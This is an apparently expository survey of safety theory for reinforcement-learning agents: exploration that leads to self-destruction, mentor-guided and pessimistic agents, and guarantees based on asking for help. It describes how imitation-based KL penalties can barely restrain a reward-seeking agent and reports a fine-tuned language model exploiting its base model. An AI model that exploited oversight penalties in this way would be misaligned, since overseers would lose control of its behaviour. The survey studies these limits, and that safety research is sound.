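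The theorem also needs the No Heaven Assumption, which states that the agent's value in the true environment $\mu$ does not approach 1:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1}.$$

The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, an agent that alternately receives rewards of 1 and 0 never has a value above 0.53. The assumption only excludes environments in which the agent can come ever closer to receiving the maximum over its whole horizon.

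Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove their "Try Everything" lemma. For any computable deterministic policy $\pi$, any recognisable context that occurs infinitely often, and any number of steps $m$, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow $\pi$ for $m$ steps from that context infinitely often.

The proof uses an environment $\nu$ that copies $\mu$ until the agent has followed $\pi$ for $m$ steps from the context $n$ times in total. After that, $\nu$ gives a reward of 1 forever. $\nu$ is computable because $\mu$ and $\pi$ are computable and a program can recognise the context.

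Suppose the agent is infinitely often one action short of completing the $n$-th attempt. It must decline that action every time, since taking it once would complete the attempt and the situation could never recur. It therefore has the same experiences in $\nu$ as in $\mu$. But in $\nu$ the optimal value at each of those moments is 1, because a single action leads to heaven. If the agent's value never rises above 0.9, say, it falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.1 infinitely often. That contradicts strong optimality in $\nu$, so the agent can be one action short of any given attempt only finitely often.

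The rest is induction on $m$:

- For $m = 1$, suppose the agent followed $\pi$ from the context only $n$ times and then stopped. Every later occurrence of the context would leave it one action short of attempt $n+1$. The context occurs infinitely often, so this is impossible.
- For larger $m$, assume the lemma for $m-1$. The agent then follows $\pi$ for $m-1$ steps from the context infinitely often. If it went on to the $m$-th step only $n$ times, every later run would again leave it one action short of attempt $n+1$.

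Even if the robot has hit the railing 500 times and gained nothing, there is a computable environment in which the 501st collision leads to permanent bliss, and a strongly optimal agent has to do well in that environment too. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

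The theorem now follows quickly. If $E$ is accessible infinitely often, the agent follows $\pi^E$ from the right context infinitely often. Count only attempts that do not overlap. Each has at least probability $\varepsilon$ of causing $E$, so

$$P(E \text{ has not happened after } N \text{ attempts}) \leq (1-\varepsilon)^N \;\longrightarrow\; 0.$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 37% after 1,000 attempts, 0.7% after 5,000 and less than 0.005% after 10,000. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible to it.

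For weakly optimal agents, the event happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, meaning that the agent no longer spends a positive share of its time in any one suitable context. A weakly optimal robot that crosses the bridge only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on never has to hit the railing, because mistakes at such rare steps don't affect its average gap. A strongly optimal robot would still have to try hitting it.

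Researchers already knew that agents with sublinear regret in ergodic environments fall into any traps that exist. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret. They add that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything whether or not the No Heaven Assumption holds. AIQI does too, because it takes every action with some minimum probability at every step. With two actions and the settings above, it would carry out a given sequence of three unwanted actions about once in 8 billion steps.

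### What "incapacitated" covers

The proof does not require the event to be bad. It also applies to the robot finding a fenced yard that it can never leave and where nothing can harm it. If both the yard and the broken railing are accessible, whichever comes first rules out the other. A robot in the yard is safe and may even be earning good rewards, but it still counts as incapacitated.

The second outcome can also arise when the danger shrinks over time. Suppose the agent's only opportunities to destroy itself carry risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. It could take all of them and still survive with probability 1/2. The risks eventually fall below any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, so its destruction counts as inaccessible.

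Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "incapacitated" would not suit a chess program, which cannot destroy itself. But they argue that a person or an autopilot would have to lose a great deal of ability before self-destruction became impossible, and point out that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous. This is plausible for a machine that moves about in the physical world, where anything able to do useful things can usually also do damage. However, this argument depends on facts about our world that are not part of the theorem. Catt's abstract goes further than the proof in stating that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated, "essentially it will die".

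The paper deliberately leaves "destruction" undefined. It could mean zero reward forever, or the point after which actions no longer affect what the agent observes. According to the paper, however, such a state might become inaccessible for some obscure reason unrelated to incapacity. An agent might also arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine, in which case it may not have been destroyed. The theorem holds for any of these definitions, and the paper suggests that a precise one could even refer to what a human judge would say about the agent's history.

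The theorem puts no bound on when the destruction happens, so it does not rule out an agent that works well for longer than anyone needs it. Asymptotic optimality also puts no bound on when good performance begins, so anyone who dismisses the danger because it may be far off has the same reason to dismiss the guarantee.

The proof relies mainly on the demand that the agent succeed in every computable environment. When Cohen presented the result on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one reader objected that these environments include universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader argued that people know this will not happen, so they can act optimally without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" it will not happen, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty also force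 a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

A smaller class of environments limits the number of experiments. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, studied an agent that always acts on the most promising environment it has not yet ruled out. In a finite class of deterministic environments, each failed experiment rules out at least one candidate, so the agent eventually acts optimally at every step. With ten environments and $\gamma = 0.9$, it falls short of the optimal value by more than 1% of the maximum for at most 460 steps. The first failed experiment may still be fatal, even in a class as small as HeavenHell, which contains only two environments.

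### Whether to give up asymptotic optimality

Some researchers still aim for asymptotic optimality. Kim and Lee suggest adding random exploration to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that also learns to predict its own behaviour. They show that the gap between its performance and optimal performance then eventually stays below a tolerance that depends on how often it explores. But this exploration makes the agent try the actions that could destroy it.

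Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, take the theorem as a reason not to let the agent explore on its own. Cohen gave similar advice on LessWrong: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He recommended leaving exploration to a person or another trusted party.

A reader there asked why the paper did not recommend Bayes-optimality. AIXI is Bayes-optimal because no other policy has a higher expected reward under its prior, but *From AGI to ASI* notes that it does not earn the most reward in every environment. A Bayes-optimal agent can keep rejecting an experiment as too dangerous, but an asymptotically optimal agent cannot do so forever.

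Cohen agreed that the Bayes-optimal agent handles the trade-off between learning and safety less badly, but replied that how much it explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. Ebtekar and Cohen likewise argue that AIXI may avoid traps or head straight for them, depending on its prior. The dogmatic priors of 2015 had already shown how much damage a bad prior can do. Cohen therefore saw guidance from a "parent" as an addition to a Bayesian agent that could steer it towards situations where learning is less dangerous.

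Another reader argued that some exploration is safe even without such help. Someone who tries a new food may not know whether they will like it but can be confident that it won't poison them. An agent with a good model of the world could likewise explore only where it is confident of avoiding permanent harm. This policy is sensible, but an agent that always followed it would not in general be asymptotically optimal because, by the lemma, an asymptotically optimal agent must also try actions that its model predicts will be fatal.

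A third proposal was to lower the standard by comparing the agent only with the best policy in a restricted class. The class would have to exclude policies that are right only by luck, since no learner can compete with those in an environment with traps. The reader who suggested this saw that the obvious restrictions fail, because even the class of all fast programs includes one that happens to choose heaven on the first step. Cohen doubted that there was a good general answer and could suggest only the guarantee in his own paper, which compares the agent with a mentor.

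## 2020 to today: agents that leave exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues call the agent with this guarantee Mentee. It resembles Inq, but when it has something to learn, it lets a mentor choose the next action instead of experimenting. The mentor may be a person or an existing program, and it may be poor at the task as long as people can trust it to avoid disaster.

A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this the better solution where it works. They doubt that it always will, because some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that a human mentor would never carry them out but also wouldn't recognise the danger.

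### Mentee

Mentee starts with beliefs about the environment and about the mentor's policy, both with finite entropy. It revises its beliefs about the mentor only at steps where the mentor acts. Let $V_{m,k}$ be the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps of the mentor's actions. It asks the mentor with probability

$$p_t = \sum_{m \geq 1} \frac{A_m}{m(m+1)}.$$

$A_m$ is the average of $\min(1, \eta V_{m,k}/m)$ over $k$ from 0 to $m-1$, where $\eta$ is a constant. No $A_m$ exceeds 1, and the weights $1/(m(m+1))$ add up to 1, so $p_t$ never exceeds 1. The terms with $k > 0$ keep Mentee likely to go on asking partway through a period of mentoring that looked informative at the start. When it does not ask, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs.

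Cohen and colleagues prove two things for bounded horizons, each with probability 1. The probability of asking goes to zero, and Mentee's value is at least the mentor's in the limit:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty} \left[ V^{\text{Mentee}}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \right] \geq 0.$$

As with Inq, the proof relies on the amount of information to gain being finite. Eventually, Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, so it rarely asks and can accurately predict what would happen if the mentor took over. It also accurately predicts the results of its own policy. Since it chooses the policy with the highest predicted value, it ends up doing at least as well as the mentor and may do better.

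A mentor also gives some protection against the dogmatic priors of 2015. If the agent believes that departing from a certain policy leads to hell, a mentor who departs from it without harm provides evidence against that belief, which AIXI would never have collected on its own.

Mentee's own actions have no such protection. If it wrongly believes that a ravine is harmless and rewarding, it may climb down without asking, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may destroy it. The guarantee allows this because it only compares Mentee with how the mentor would do from the current history onward, so a Mentee that chose hell in HeavenHell would still satisfy the guarantee. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* therefore groups this guarantee with asymptotic optimality, as a standard that does not penalize earlier errors.

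Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a 10×10 grid. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Other cells contained dispensers, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, although it asked for help on only 6.7% of steps.

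The experiment was small, and its design favoured Mentee. The mentor already knew what the other three agents could discover only by falling into a trap, and Mentee's list of possible mentors included the true one. The reward of −30 in a trap also makes the comparison with those three agents depend mostly on survival, since one step in a trap cancels the average reward from 40 steps at a dispenser. That reward lies outside the theory's range of 0 to 1, though rescaling could fix this. The comparison with the mentor is a better test of Mentee's ability to find reward, because the mentor never fell into a trap either.

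### The pessimistic agent

To make the agent's own decisions safer, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replaced expected reward with a worst case. Their agent ranks its models of the world by how strongly it believes in them and keeps the likeliest ones until together they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. It then follows the policy whose lowest value in any of these models is highest:

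$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

Suppose the agent assigns probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to three models. A risky policy is worth 0.9 in the first model and nothing in the other two, while a cautious one is worth 0.5 in all three. An ordinary Bayesian agent prefers the risky policy, which has an expected value of 0.81. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models and chooses the cautious policy. With $\beta = 0.85$, it keeps only the first and chooses the risky policy.

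Such an agent would explore very little by itself, so it needs a rule for when to ask the mentor. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates what the mentor would earn. It asks the mentor when this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. With that margin, the agent asks with probability 5% if the mentor seems likely to earn 0.1 more than the agent's worst-case value. It also asks whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

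Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent, too, does at least as well as the mentor in the limit, and that the probability of it asking the mentor goes to zero. They assume that the agent's models include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that real rewards always exceed some positive minimum. Planning for the worst case does not limit the agent's performance forever, because all the models it keeps eventually become nearly as accurate as the true environment at predicting the results of the actions it takes.

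### Respecting precedent

Their safety theorem, "Probably Respecting Precedent", concerns any event $E$ that has not yet happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The agent's designers don't need to know how to describe $E$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, so either the mentor causes it first, when the agent asks for help, or $E$ never happens.

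The proof uses a model $\mu_E$ that copies the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 for ever. It is the mirror image of the model in the destruction theorem, which promises heaven after one more attempt. Let $c_E$ be the ratio of the starting weights, $w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$. As long as $E$ has not happened, the two models predict every observation equally well, so the ratio stays the same:

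$$w(\mu_E \mid h_{<t}) = c_E\, w(\mu \mid h_{<t}).$$

The models that the agent leaves out have a combined weight of less than $1-\beta$, so if $\mu_E$ has more weight than that, the agent must have kept it. Any policy whose next action would cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent follows a policy with a positive worst-case value if there is one and otherwise asks the mentor, so it does not cause $E$ itself.

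The argument fails only if misleading evidence reduces the weight of the true environment so far that $\mu_E$ drops out. This is unlikely. By a standard result in probability theory, Doob's inequality, the chance that the weight of the truth ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. The agent might drop $\mu_E$ only if $w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$ fell to $(1-\beta)/c_E$, so

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

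Suppose the true environment starts with a weight of $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$. Then $\mu_E$ starts with a weight of $10^{-5}$. To limit the risk to 1%, $1-\beta$ must be $10^{-7}$, so the agent has to consider models that cover 99.99999% of its belief. With $\beta = 0.99$, the bound is −999 and guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action at first, so that the agent learns more about the true environment. If this raised $w(\mu)$ to 0.5, $1-\beta$ could be $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

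The constant $c_E$ may be a bigger problem. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program, an event with $c_E = 0.001$ can take only about ten bits to describe. For an event that takes 100 bits, $c_E$ is about $10^{-30}$, and the agent would need a $\beta$ extremely close to 1.

The theorem has other limits too:

- Nobody can compute the agent's beliefs for a rich class of models. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will keep some of the benefits.
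- The true environment must be in the class, and so must $\mu_E$. The theorem ensures this by limiting how hard $E$ may be to recognise. If the class contains every environment that a program can simulate in polynomial time, for example, a program must also be able to check for $E$ in polynomial time.
- The mentor must be trustworthy. Once $E$ has happened, even through the mentor, the theorem no longer stops the agent from causing it again.
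- The proof does not distinguish harmful events from harmless ones. It applies equally to the first explosion in a laboratory and the first successful vaccine.

Pessimism also doesn't turn the agent into a copy of its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, "heads" earns 1, "tails" earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. However high $\beta$ is, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half. An observer who tests whether the agent's choices come from a fair coin will eventually be 99% sure that they do not.

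That observer's conclusion is itself an unprecedented event, which the agent is supposed to avoid causing. The two theorems are compatible because the safety theorem does not cover the mentor's actions. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the choice that finally convinces the observer will almost certainly be one of the mentor's own coin flips. The agent can therefore create situations in which an ordinary action by the mentor triggers the event, so people have to trust the mentor in those situations as well as in the ones the mentor would normally meet.

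### Why a record of the mentor's behaviour is not enough

Training a model to imitate a trusted person, and penalising the agent for departing from the imitation, might avoid the questions. Developers of language models use a penalty of this kind, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here the divergence measures how much evidence the agent's actions would give that the agent, rather than the imitation, chose them.

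*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that the penalty may restrain an agent very little if the imitation is Bayesian. The proof also uses models that agree until an event $E$ and then differ. For every model of the trusted person, there is another that behaves identically until $E$ and then pursues reward almost perfectly. If the switch adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, the second model starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the first one's weight, and no data from before $E$ can reduce this ratio.

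After $E$, the imitation must therefore give the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$, so an agent that adopts this behaviour incurs a penalty of at most about $\Delta$ bits. If $\Delta = 30$, the imitation may give the behaviour a probability of only about one in a billion, but the agent's total penalty for switching to it is about 30 bits over its whole lifetime, even if the person would never act that way. More training data helps only by making the simplest remaining unprecedented event more complex, and this happens extremely slowly.

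The paper also reports an experiment in which an agent fine-tuned from a language model exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. The result was bad but not catastrophic. The paper's proposed remedy is an imitator that asks the person it imitates for help when it is uncertain. Its safety depends on someone being available to answer in new situations. The ideal version is intractable, so it could not be tested.

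### Guarantees that count earlier mistakes

The guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent start from the current history. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) instead bounds regret from the beginning, so the loss from falling into a trap counts in full. Its agent can delegate an action to an advisor. The bound assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and that in every state it takes an optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon > 0$.

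The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It uses a form of Thompson sampling, but takes an action itself only if the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates. In HeavenHell, it would delegate the first action, see the advisor choose heaven, and know which environment it was in. The advisor can be far from optimal, since an $\epsilon$ of 1% is enough for the agent to find the best action eventually.

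Kosoy proves that regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and that the number of delegations is on the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Looking 10,000 times as far ahead therefore cuts the regret bound tenfold, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. The guarantee requires a safe advisor and finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues point out that the method can't be used in their setting, where the agent may never see the same state twice.

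With infinitely many possible situations, an agent needs some other way to apply what it has learned. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume "local generalization", which means that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, using it in a similar one adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe over $T$ steps almost as reliably as the mentor, while asking for help on a shrinking fraction of steps.

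They first prove that this assumption is not enough. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions carries no risk. The other carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000 per step. An agent that lives for a million steps and asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections untested, where it guesses wrong about half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in 75,000, although the mentor is certain to avoid it. As $T$ grows, the worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero for any agent that asks on a vanishing fraction of steps.

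The solution is to assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner. Another is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which the class allows every combination of actions, though using it also requires that situations not be too concentrated in a few places. The agent runs a standard learning algorithm but asks for help if the current situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor take the proposed action. Because the algorithm limits the number of mistakes and the distance rule limits the danger of each one, the total added risk of catastrophe goes to zero as $T$ grows.

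*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It compares the agent and mentor from the same starting state, so an agent that goes to hell while the mentor goes to heaven has regret $T-1$. The algorithm never observes rewards or risks, so its protection against catastrophe holds for any definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. One such definition counts drifting into states that the mentor would have avoided as a catastrophe. An agent that rarely drifts into such states and usually copies the mentor's actions must earn nearly as much as the mentor.

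The regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants and other factors, an agent with $n=1$ asks on about 3% of a million steps. With $n=10$ it asks on about 53%, and it would need $10^{22}$ steps to get down to 10%. The agent must also observe the state fully, know the class of possible mentor policies and measure distances between states perfectly. The last requirement amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

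In the most recent work, Ebtekar and Cohen return to Bayesian pessimism, now with several mentors. Once their agent has learned to expect high rewards, it avoids new situations where it cannot rule out low ones, which the paper's title calls "golden handcuffs". Its regret against the best mentor grows as $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ for small $\epsilon > 0$, whereas the 2020 guarantees gave no rate. Ignoring $\epsilon$ and constants, that is an average loss of about 0.01 per step over a million steps. The agent also never takes unsafe actions that are simple to describe and that the mentors would never take. It can avoid irrecoverable states only to the extent that its mentors do.
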